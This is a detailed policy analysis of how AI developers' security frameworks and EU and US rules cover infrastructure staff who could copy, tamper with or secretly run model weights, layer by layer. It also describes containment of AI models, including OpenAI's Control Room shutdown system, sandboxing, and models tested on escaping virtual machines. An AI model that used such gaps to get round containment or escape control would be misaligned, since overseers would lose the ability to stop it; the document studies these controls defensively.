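After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. The August post describes stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, and network controls that should hold even if one service fails. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges," meaning permissions that stay active. This reduction would limit administrators as well as models if it applies to staff accounts, which the post doesn't specify.

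OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) addresses lower layers. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It uses "virtual machines to further isolate the workload from the underlying computer" and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to escape.

A virtual machine makes it harder for a model to reach the hypervisor, but by itself it doesn't keep out the hypervisor's administrator. A developer that adds virtual machines to contain its models therefore also adds a group of staff who have access from the layer below. The internet barrier is more useful against staff, because it would also stop administrators, except the network engineers who maintain it, from sending a copy of the weights directly to an outside address.

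OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, described in The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If someone stops the job, these requests start failing within 35 seconds, a delay that arises because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.

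Of the controls in these documents, Control Room comes closest to addressing secret use, which RAND doesn't cover because it focuses on theft. An employee who ran an unreleased model for his own purposes through the normal research software would need a registered job. OpenAI also constantly checks for models running outside the system. This matters most for server administrators, because they decide what software their machines run. How far Control Room restrains staff depends on who can change its settings.

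The Preparedness Framework requires workload isolation, network segmentation and limited access for High models, but only in general terms. It lists sandboxing and limits on internet access as potential safeguards. It doesn't mention virtual machines or Control Room, so OpenAI could stop using either without amending the framework.

| Measure | Where OpenAI or the press describes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
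| Several people approve changes to critical infrastructure | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Promise for High models |
| Encrypted weights, screened personnel, access controls on hosting infrastructure | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Description of practice in a document written to meet legal duties |
| Stronger isolation and fewer standing privileges | August 2026 post | Practice, still incomplete when OpenAI described it |
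| Better collection of security logs, and AI models that continuously test the defenses | August 2026 post | Work in progress |
| Training without internet access, inside virtual machines | November 2026 post | Practice |
| Control Room and safety cases for agents | The Insider's report | Practice |
| A framework that combines monitoring, alignment and security | August 2026 post | Intention, without a date |

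### Whose staff run the machines

OpenAI's models have depended on other companies' hardware for years. In 2023 the company said its unreleased weights stayed within OpenAI and Microsoft. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips at the Texas site of Stargate, a data center program that OpenAI runs with partners including Oracle. Hardware fails daily at that scale, so technicians would be replacing parts all the time.

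Each additional host brings its own storage, network and hardware staff, so several workforces that never deal with each other may handle the weights of one model. The developer then needs either the same terms for every host or a separate assessment of each.

Neither framework names a hosting company or requires hosts to match OpenAI's own controls. The closest wording is the promise to vet and monitor suppliers, in a supply chain passage that also mentions software libraries. Vetting could mean a demanding audit of a host's administrators or a yearly questionnaire. Anthropic's 2025 requirement that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" is also vague about how compliance is checked, but it at least gives partners a standard to meet. OpenAI's contracts are not public and may include strict terms.

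### What outsiders have examined

The outside review of version 2 focused on the capability thresholds. The reviewer was "moderately worried" about them, especially the one for cyberattacks, because cyberattack capability is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. The thresholds also matter for infrastructure staff because OpenAI's security controls become mandatory only when a model crosses one.

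In November 2026, OpenAI began giving outside assessors a secure workspace on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four specialize in studying AI models, and they evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They could find that a model can escape its virtual machine, but judging whether a host's administrators could read that machine's memory takes different expertise.

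Security auditors do that work. OpenAI reports ISO 27001 certification, regular SOC 2 Type II audits, and outside penetration tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, it should periodically publish summaries of the audit findings.

### Grades for each layer

The Preparedness Framework column shows the grades for a High model, because the framework contains no controls for Critical. The first six rows apply to OpenAI's own staff.

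| Layer | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Wording behind the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Implied | By reference | Approval of all modifications to infrastructure; alignment with ISO 27017 |
| Firmware | Implied | By reference | The same, applied to updates |
| Remote console | Implied | By reference | The same, applied to start-up settings |
| Storage | Implied | Implied | Need-to-know access; encryption of stored weights |
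| Network | Named | Named | "Network segmentation and controls"; controls for network risks |
| Physical machines | Named | Named | "Physical and datacenter security"; security of "hosting infrastructure" |
| Cloud provider's staff, physical machines | Named | Named | The same wording |
| Cloud provider's staff, storage | Silent | Implied | Encryption of stored weights |
| Cloud provider's staff, all other layers | Silent | Silent | Only the vetting of suppliers |

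OpenAI aligns its own security program with ISO 27017, an international standard for cloud security, so that reference covers OpenAI's staff but not a hosting provider's. The physical security grades do cover a provider's staff, because a promise of data center security would mean little if it excluded rented buildings. The encryption promise also applies to the weights wherever they are, so a provider's storage administrator would have to keep every backup encrypted.

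## What do Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI commit to?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, which develops the Grok models, run much of their own hardware, so they often employ the people who manage their hypervisors, storage and data centers. Only Amazon's policy clearly deals with these people more fully than Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Amazon describes its server design, including the firmware, and the separation between data center staff and software staff, but mostly as current practice and not as a promise. Google pairs dangerous capabilities with RAND's security levels, but it only recommends those levels and has adopted RAND's goals without the measures. Microsoft and xAI rely largely on outside standards, and the security measures in Meta's risk thresholds mainly concern access to the weights.

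When a developer employs the staff who run its hardware, any promise about insiders or employees plainly covers them. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders in 2025 led to a dispute about whether Amazon's staff counted as insiders, but nobody would dispute that an Amazon storage administrator who looks after Amazon's own models does. A short, general commitment can therefore cover far more infrastructure staff at Google or Microsoft than at a developer that rents its hardware. It is less clear whether such a commitment covers contractors who guard the buildings or replace parts, since they may work for another firm.

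### Google's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and recommends a security level for each. The newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July was 3.1, dated April 17, 2026.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
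| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people helped most are unlikely to be strong enough to steal the weights |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Defenders can adapt, so higher security isn't worth its cost to innovation |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | SL2+ | The harm is slower, and society can build defenses |
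| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the weights alone would provide only part of the benefit |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

Version 3.0, from September 2025, already matched the last capability with SL4, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The April 2026 update raised the three misuse capabilities to SL2+, a level that isn't in RAND's scheme. SL2+ consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind writes that these measures "may include" dedicated insider risk teams, background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access, tests that simulate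 strong attackers, and round-the-clock incident response.

Under SL2+, Google would presumably check a hypervisor administrator's background, because her access is sensitive. But none of the listed measures would change how she takes a snapshot or who has to approve it.

Google's reason for stopping at SL2+ on weapons is also odd if the concern is insiders. Google argues that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to threaten the weights "at the level of OC3 groups as defined by RAND." That is probably right about a gang with a million dollars, but RAND's OC3 category also includes a lone employee with few resources and significant access. A storage administrator with a grievance needs no money to copy a volume. Google's extra insider measures suggest that it sees this problem, although its stated reason doesn't address it.

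### When Google may use less

A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level may proceed if its deployment safeguards are adequate, where the framework requires them, and one of three statements about its security is true:

- The weights have the recommended level of protection.
- Google "otherwise" judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models.
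- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The second condition makes the levels advisory. If the rest of the industry kept similar models at SL2, Google could keep its own at SL2 and still comply. OpenAI has a similar exception but must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google only needs to match the others, and its framework doesn't specifically require it to announce that it has used the exception.

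Google DeepMind defends this by arguing that its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them, and that SL4 in particular "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole." The argument has some force for theft, because guarding Google's copy achieves less if a thief can get an equally dangerous model from a less careful company. It is much weaker for an insider who tampers with a Google model that millions of people rely on, because a competitor's security doesn't affect that harm.

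The security condition applies to further development as well as release, which matters because infrastructure staff handle the checkpoints long before a launch. Google says it uses early tests and "alert thresholds" to notice when a model is getting close to a capability level. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. This describes its practice but leaves Google to decide which safeguards to apply and when.

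*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes SL2+ as an improvement but concludes that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability." This criticism is fair in the case of infrastructure staff, because a decision that existing protection was adequate would probably rest on details of hypervisors and storage systems that only people inside the company know.

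### Borrowing a level without its measures

Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that "SL3" and "SL4" refer to RAND's "security goals and principles", not to RAND's benchmarks, which contain the concrete measures. It also quotes RAND's caution that the benchmarks are only guidance.

A developer that adopts SL3 in this sense aims to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. It doesn't commit to RAND's caps on the number of people with access, two-person approvals, screening every six months or rule for suppliers. A developer that adopts SL4 aims to stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, but isn't obliged to use hardware limits on outgoing data.

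Whether following RAND's SL3 goal rather than its checklist draws more attention to infrastructure staff depends on the company. RAND's benchmarks never mention hypervisors, so a company could complete every SL3 measure it noticed and still give little thought to hypervisor administrators. It couldn't honestly claim to have met the SL3 goal, because those administrators are insiders who could reach the weights. Google employs many such people itself, so the goal covers them directly, whereas a company that rents its hardware could dispute whether its provider's staff count as insiders. On this view, the goal requires more of Google than the checklist would.

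The disadvantage of a goal is that outsiders cannot easily check whether a company meets it. An auditor can find out whether two people approved a firmware update, but whether a company would "likely thwart" a determined hypervisor administrator is a matter of opinion until an administrator makes an attempt. RAND's benchmarks were at least a shared list for comparing companies.

Footnotes to Google's SL3 and SL4 recommendations describe what each level "may include." For SL3, Google lists measures "to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure, and prevent data exfiltration." Preventing unilateral access is the measure most relevant to infrastructure staff. If no one can access the weights alone, a storage administrator can't copy them without another person's approval, and neither can an engineer who could read a server's memory through the hypervisor. For SL4, Google adds isolation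 of the weights, "enhanced data center security" and further hardening of infrastructure. This is the framework's only mention of data centers.

Google's security aims are also wider than RAND's, because its measures are supposed to prevent "unauthorized modification" of the weights as well as theft. RAND considers tampering only as a step toward theft, so its levels give little guidance on preventing tampering for other purposes. For AI research, Google concedes that RAND's scheme "is not specifically designed to address this case" but calls it the most useful reference available.

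### Theft by insiders and misuse by insiders

Google treats an insider who steals a model differently from one who misuses it. SL2+ adds protections against theft for the three misuse capabilities. For insider misuse of models with these capabilities, Google DeepMind currently considers its baseline controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions," enough and writes that additional measures "are not required."

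The framework therefore lists background checks both as an extra measure under SL2+ and as part of the existing baseline. If Google already checks everyone with sensitive access, this part of SL2+ adds nothing. The dedicated insider risk teams may be new or may already exist.

The baseline controls are weakest against people at the lower layers. Access restrictions stop an engineer on another product from opening an unreleased model, but they may not stop a server administrator, who decides what software runs on a machine, from starting a private copy there. Google's framework covers "high-risk internal deployments" for advanced research models, with monitoring and limits on what the model can do, but it defines these as releases to employees, which excludes a copy that somebody runs in secret.

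### Microsoft: the full stack, by way of outside standards

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's May 2026 document. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The change log lists no changes specifically about security.

Microsoft says in its policy that because it "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed," it takes an integrated "full-stack approach," with safeguards at the infrastructure, model and system layers. This is the closest the policy comes to covering hypervisors and firmware, but it is too general to change anyone's work. For example, an administrator could install firmware alone without violating it.

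Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. High-risk models get security that protects "against most cybercrime groups and insider threats," which is nearly RAND's definition of SL3. Microsoft doesn't define an insider threat, but its own hypervisor and storage administrators would be insiders on any ordinary reading. It has many of them because it runs a public cloud.

The strictest rule for the staff who run the hardware is one of Microsoft's examples for high-risk models. It restricts who may access the weights of Microsoft's most capable models, with exceptions for core research and for the safety and security teams. Storage administrators aren't on any of those teams, so the rule, taken as written, would require Microsoft to keep the weights unreadable to them, for instance by encrypting the files and leaving the keys with the security team. Microsoft promises to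 encrypt the weights but doesn't specify who holds the keys. The rule is less clear for hypervisor administrators, who have no permission to use the weights but may still be able to reach them.

Microsoft says security practices for critical-risk models need more work before they can be effective. It says the requirements will "likely include" hardened, tamper-resistant workstations and "physical bandwidth limitations between devices or networks containing weights and the outside world." The bandwidth limits resemble RAND's SL4 and would slow off-site backups as much as theft. The workstations are for developers, and Microsoft mentions no equivalent for the people who maintain the servers.

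Microsoft will also apply best practice "as relevant and appropriate" from a list of outside sources that includes RAND's 2024 report, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53. It uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark "to guide robustness requirements" for unreleased weights and critical infrastructure, but it does not name a level for any capability. Google states in a footnote which half of RAND's report it adopts, whereas Microsoft does not say whether it has adopted the report's goals, its measures or only its vocabulary.

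Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. That is a firmer consequence than Google attaches to its security levels, although Microsoft alone judges whether a risk is sufficiently reduced.

### Amazon names its own machines

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, but METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed it in a March 2025 comparison. The framework has a security appendix of about three pages, much of it about the hardware and staff of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The appendix names AWS's Graviton processors, its Trainium AI chips, and a server design called Nitro.

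Nitro matters most for infrastructure staff. In an ordinary virtualized server, the hypervisor runs on the same processor as the customers' virtual machines. According to Amazon, Nitro components "offload almost all traditional functions of a hypervisor" to separate hardware and firmware modules, which also provide encrypted virtual storage and networking. Customers can then run their software directly on the physical machine, without a hypervisor. Amazon claims that its design gives people no way to access the Nitro modules or the server's main board, and calls this Zero Operator Access. It supports the claim with a public design review by the security firm NCC Group.

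If the claim holds, these servers have no hypervisor administrator who can read their memory, and authority over the machine moves to the engineers who write and release the Nitro firmware. Amazon says that "two-person rules govern all code check-ins," so anyone trying to slip a back door into the firmware would presumably need a careless or complicit colleague. The framework doesn't specify who approves the release of a firmware update.

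Amazon lists four services where it has removed all human access to the machines: the Nitro-based server fleet, a key management service, and two services that run customers' programs. The list includes no storage service. For other services, operators can collect logs and run pre-approved operations through tools, without logging in to the machines. Amazon also has rules for emergency access, which RAND was "particularly concerned" about. It requires checks and permission beforehand, logs every action, and raises an alarm for some sensitive ones.

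Amazon encrypts model data and checkpoints in storage, with keys that depend on the key management service, and nobody can log in to the machines that protect those keys. A storage administrator who copies the volume for the nightly backup therefore gets an encrypted file. To read the weights, she would have to be in one of the permission groups that may use the data, which Amazon says it audits regularly and keeps as small as possible. Encryption doesn't stop her from deleting or withholding the file.

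The physical side is just as specific:

- People who build and operate the data centers "do not have logical access to the software layers" of the services running there.
- Entry is "limited to screened personnel within specific job functions and with specific approvals."
- An employee who doesn't work in the building every day must apply, with a business reason, for temporary access tied to a task.
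- Amazon logs and films entries and keeps the records for at least ten years.

The first of these rules is unusual because it limits the combination of access one person can have. A technician who can remove a drive can't also log in to find out which drive holds a model, and a software engineer who knows where the model is can't easily enter the data center. Amazon would mainly have to worry about two such people working together.

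Amazon's rules for insider threats are narrower than its hardware design. Amazon doesn't define an insider, but the heading "workforce vetting and careful monitoring for insider threats" refers to employees. They undergo background checks where local law allows, and Amazon monitors their access to sensitive resources, such as code repositories, wiki pages and design documents, for unusual patterns. This rule doesn't cover a technician who visits the same rack too often, though the separate data center monitoring might detect this.

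Nearly all of this is description. Amazon presents the appendix as a "brief summary of existing baseline security controls," and it promises only that security for its frontier models "will build on" that foundation. It could change how Nitro works without breaking a commitment. (Amazon's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure scheme for AI developers, sends readers to the same appendix for its security practices.)

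The binding commitment in Amazon's framework is that if a model crosses a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, Amazon won't deploy it publicly until it has appropriate safeguards. An unreleased model is still on Amazon's servers, where the controls on staff depend on Amazon continuing its current practice. Amazon has disclosed much more than Google about what its administrators can't do today, but less about what it would do for a more dangerous model.

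### Meta's thresholds and xAI's attackers

Meta announced the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on April 8, 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It replaces the Frontier AI Framework and sets three risk thresholds. For a high-risk model, Meta will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls to model weights," along with protections against tampering and theft. For a critical-risk model, it promises heightened access controls overseen by its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable." The promise is therefore worded more weakly for the more dangerous model.

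Access controls on the weights cover a storage administrator, since someone would have to decide whether he may read them. The thresholds set no rules for the hypervisor, the firmware or the server room. For models at moderate risk or below, security depends on how Meta plans to release them. That makes sense because Meta publishes the weights of some models for anyone to download, and those weights don't need protection from theft.

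Meta also says it can't simply continue developing a critical-risk model under tighter security. Strictly limiting access to the weights would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development," because development requires a larger team to work with the model. Some experts in RAND's interviews similarly thought drastic cuts to the access list infeasible, but their dispute was about researchers. Restricting access for storage and hypervisor administrators wouldn't take the model away from anyone who needs it for research.

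Developers may publish more detail with each model. Meta promises to accompany its releases with a preparedness report that includes an overview of its model weight security and its practices "against external or internal threats."

xAI (2026) names a wider range of attackers than any of the other four companies. Its framework of June 30, 2026 commits it to a documented "Security Goal" that identifies whom its protections are designed to stop, "including sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors." RAND reserves the leading state hackers for SL4 and SL5, and Anthropic's 2025 list excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. But a list of intended opponents isn't a claim to be able to stop them. xAI gives no budget, skill level or degree of confidence for any of them, and its security section doesn't define an insider.

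xAI describes its measures briefly. It encrypts the weights, grants access by role, and uses "real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorized transfer." The monitoring could affect storage staff, who would have to check that xAI had authorized the nightly copy. The same section has more text on protections against distillation than on theft of the weights.

xAI says it has adopted security standards based on NIST SP 800-171, supported by SOC 2 evaluations. RAND's SL3 also includes SP 800-171, which has rules for maintenance, configuration changes and physical access. xAI's choice of standard therefore matches one part of SL3, but it doesn't include SL3's limits on people or insider program.

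xAI has revised its policy quickly. xAI (2025) called the August 2025 version a Risk Management Framework, and xAI replaced it that December with one that it said complied with California's law on frontier AI. Both versions promised to address information security.

### Grades for each layer

The grades below are for a company's own employees. Google's grades assume that the company applies the recommended level and the measures it gives as examples. Microsoft's are for a high-risk model, and Meta's cover only the table of risk thresholds in its framework.

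| Layer | Google, SL2+ | Google, SL3 | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta, thresholds | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Silent | Implied | By reference | Named | Silent | By reference |
| Firmware | Silent | Implied | By reference | Named | Silent | By reference |
| Remote console | Silent | Implied | By reference | Implied | Silent | By reference |
| Storage | Silent | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |
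| Network | Silent | Implied | Implied | Named | Silent | By reference |
| Physical machines | Silent | Implied | By reference | Named | Silent | By reference |

Google's SL2+ grades may look harsh, but "By reference" requires the standard a company adopts to contain the content, and RAND mentions firmware, storage and buildings in its benchmarks, which Google leaves out. The insider measures at SL2+ concern who gets hired and who investigates, so the nightly backup could run as before. The SL3 grades for firmware and remote consoles are generous because they depend on reading "unilateral access" to include that of an engineer who could expose the weights by changing a machine's low-level settings. At SL4, the grade for physical machines rises to Named.

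Amazon is rated only "Implied" for remote consoles because it doesn't mention management controllers. If its claim that nobody can access the main system board is accurate, that would rule out an ordinary console session.

Microsoft and xAI have the same grade for several layers, but xAI's commitment is somewhat firmer. xAI says it has adopted standards based on a particular NIST publication, while Microsoft draws on several as it sees fit.

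Few of the grades also apply to an outside host's staff. Amazon's entry rule applies to "personnel," so a contractor who replaces drives would need screening and approval too. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI promise to encrypt the weights, which would limit an outside storage administrator as much as an internal one. Google's "enhanced data center security" at SL4 would cover a rented building.

### Other developers' models on the same machines

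Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models for other developers, including Anthropic's Claude, but each company wrote its framework for its own models. Their frameworks therefore don't fill the gap that Anthropic and OpenAI leave around hosting staff. Amazon limits its commitments to "frontier models developed by Amazon." Microsoft's framework covers its own models and those it has substantially modified, meaning that the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

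The promises that cover an administrator can thus depend on whose model she is handling. Microsoft has promised to protect its own high-risk models against insider threats, which include its storage engineers. If one of those engineers handles an OpenAI model instead, Microsoft's framework doesn't apply, and OpenAI's own documents promise little that covers her beyond encryption and the vetting of suppliers. The contract between the two companies may cover her thoroughly, but outsiders can't read it.

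The hosts probably don't run separate security for each model. Amazon says its whole server fleet uses the Nitro design, so a customer who rents those machines benefits from it whether or not a safety policy mentions the customer's model. But the customer is then relying on a product that Amazon can change, with no promise about dangerous capabilities. A developer that wanted such a promise would have to get it written into the contract.

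### Published comparisons

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including those of all five companies here. It lists model weight security, defined as measures "to prevent model weight access by unauthorized actors," among the components the policies share.

METR's comparison is less useful for judging who the measures cover. Its definition puts Amazon's three pages on hardware and staff in the same category as Meta's sentences on access controls. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is also in that category, even though it excluded employees with standing access to the weights. The comparison also uses versions that companies have since replaced, including Google's version 3.0 and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

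The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, covers more recent documents in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and is more critical. It acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach, but concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack measurable thresholds, "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority."

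The lack of audits is the most serious of these gaps for infrastructure staff. It would matter less that Google commits to goals rather than specific measures if an independent expert regularly tested whether a Google hypervisor administrator could reach the weights and published the results. Google says only that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but Anthropic doesn't require the reviewers of its Risk Reports to know about data centers.

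## What do laws and regulatory codes require about insiders with infrastructure access?

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers covers infrastructure staff better than most company policies do. Developers that follow its security chapter promise to defend against insiders and to account for every stored copy of a model's weights. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an outside audit. All of these rules put the duty on the model's developer, so they affect a hosting company's administrators only through what the developer demands of that company.

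### The EU code's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. One way to comply is to follow the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The EU has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but signing it is voluntary and is not conclusive proof.

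In the chapter's sixth commitment, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity "for their models and their physical infrastructure" against unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. This covers more than RAND's scheme, because a server administrator who secretly ran an unreleased model would have gained unauthorized access, even if the weights never moved.

Each signatory must define a Security Goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against," which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors." xAI, which signed this chapter, uses the same term and a similar list in its own framework. The Code doesn't specify how capable an insider the developer must be able to stop.

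The Code defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources," and also includes accidental leaks. A cloud provider's hypervisor administrator fits that wording, which doesn't mention an employer. The examples suggest a narrower reading, since the senior managers, senior researcher, disgruntled employees and industrial spies in them all work for the developer or have infiltrated it. But the Code's rule for doubtful cases is to read every measure in light of its purpose of reducing serious risks from AI models. That favors including the administrator, who can do as much damage with the weights as a disgruntled employee can.

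Anthropic's May 2025 exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders would have been hard to reconcile with this definition, because the exclusion depended on the kind of access that makes someone an insider under the Code. Anthropic later signed the Code and removed the exclusion in February 2026.

The list of possible insiders also includes senior managers, whom RAND's SL3 measures barely address. The Code's eighth commitment supports including them by having developers assign oversight of risk to a board committee or an independent body, above the executives. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives developers a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities among every level of their organization and any outside auditors, but it gives no role to a host.

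### Unencrypted weights, interfaces and buildings

An appendix to the Code lists the security measures. These are the ones most relevant to infrastructure staff:

| Aim | Wording of the measure | Effect on the staff's work |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" | The backup system that receives the nightly copy must be in the registry |
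| Prevent unauthorized copying | Alerts "in case of copying to unmanaged devices" | The nightly backup triggers no alert if the backup system is managed |
| Protect weights in temporary storage | Weights are "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory" | A hypervisor administrator may not take a snapshot that saves decrypted weights to disk |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | The machine's administrators should not be able to read its memory |
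| Harden interfaces | "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access to model parameters" | Little, because these staff work beneath the interface |
| Prevent unauthorized entry | Data centers open to "required personnel only," with regular inspections | A technician with a work order still gets in |

The rule on decrypted weights is stricter than anything comparable in RAND's benchmarks, which never mention snapshots. It also applies when the weights are most vulnerable, while the model is running and encryption in storage no longer protects them.

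Confidential computing is an even more important case, because RAND leaves it until SL4 while the Code lists it for every model the chapter covers. The Code qualifies the measure with "as appropriate", but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk, and signatories recognize that this will often mean using at least the state of the art. A developer that skipped confidential computing would therefore need a reason. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but they must justify the change.

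The encryption rule offers less protection on rented machines. Signatories should store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside the server. This is a weaker barrier against whoever administers the server than having a separate team hold the keys.

For interfaces to the weights, signatories authorize only the software and people that need access, check the list at least every six months, and limit how much data can come out. Unlike RAND, the Code doesn't cap the number of people. Like RAND's caps, the measure probably doesn't cover a storage administrator.

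The rule on background checks suits infrastructure staff better. It covers employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control that access. The phrase "might reasonably obtain" clearly covers people who are able to reach the weights in practice, which RAND's "access" does not clearly do. A developer would therefore have to check its own hypervisor administrators even if none of them had permission to open the file. It is less clear whether the developer must have the host's administrators checked, because the rule's stated aim is to stop insiders from gaining "work-related access with the Signatory," meaning the developer.

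The measures against insiders also include training on how to recognize and report them, and periodic integrity tests of staff. Two others, using virtual machines to stop a model from copying itself out and checking the training data for tampering, have little to do with staff who maintain machines.

Many of the measures protect "unreleased" weights, a word that OpenAI also uses in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the Code, protection lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them, so a model that customers can use only through a service still counts as unreleased. The Code exempts a model if a more capable one is already available to download, since a thief would gain little.

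### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies can leave at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information.

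Signatories promise to protect "their models," so Anthropic is responsible for Claude's weights on Amazon's servers, and Amazon's own signature doesn't cover them.

The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must normally give the office a report that describes its Security Goal and every security measure, and explains how closely they align with guidance such as RAND's report. The signatory may redact only what national security laws require. The public may see a summary at most, so the office could learn details that outsiders could not, such as how a developer restricts access by its hosting company's staff.

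The signatory must also include any available reports from outside security reviews. The Code calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate," and the signatory makes that judgment itself.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can require a developer to produce documents and further information and, if these are insufficient, can evaluate the model. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

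The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their physical infrastructure and keep both humans and AI from stealing a model. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so it is unclear whether the Commission asked about hosting staff.

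It could ask the developer who can read a server's memory and who approves firmware updates, but the developer would have to get the answers from its host. These powers apply to model developers, so the host would not have to answer questions about a model that another company developed. The duty to report theft has the same weakness. A signatory has five days to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, after becoming aware of it. If a host's storage administrator copied the weights, the evidence is probably in the host's logs, and the five days may not start until the host notices and tells the developer.

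### California and New York require a description

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires a large developer to ["write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish"](Plural Policy) a safety framework.

California's frontier model disclosure law requires the developers it covers to describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties," in the wording of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

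The phrase "internal or external" covers a cloud provider's storage administrator whether or not she counts as an insider, which is the point in dispute under Anthropic's policy. "Modification" covers tampering. "Transfer" is narrower than the Code's "unauthorised access" because it leaves out someone who secretly runs a model without moving it. The word "unauthorized" is also unclear on rented machines. The administrator's employer has authorized her nightly backup, but it isn't clear whether the developer must have authorized it too.

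The law sets no security standard. A developer must describe its practices and how it takes account of national and international standards (DLA Piper, 2025), but it chooses both the practices and the standards. It must then "implement" what it describes, so a developer that publishes a two-person rule for firmware updates and then ignores it breaks the law, while one that never mentions firmware probably doesn't.

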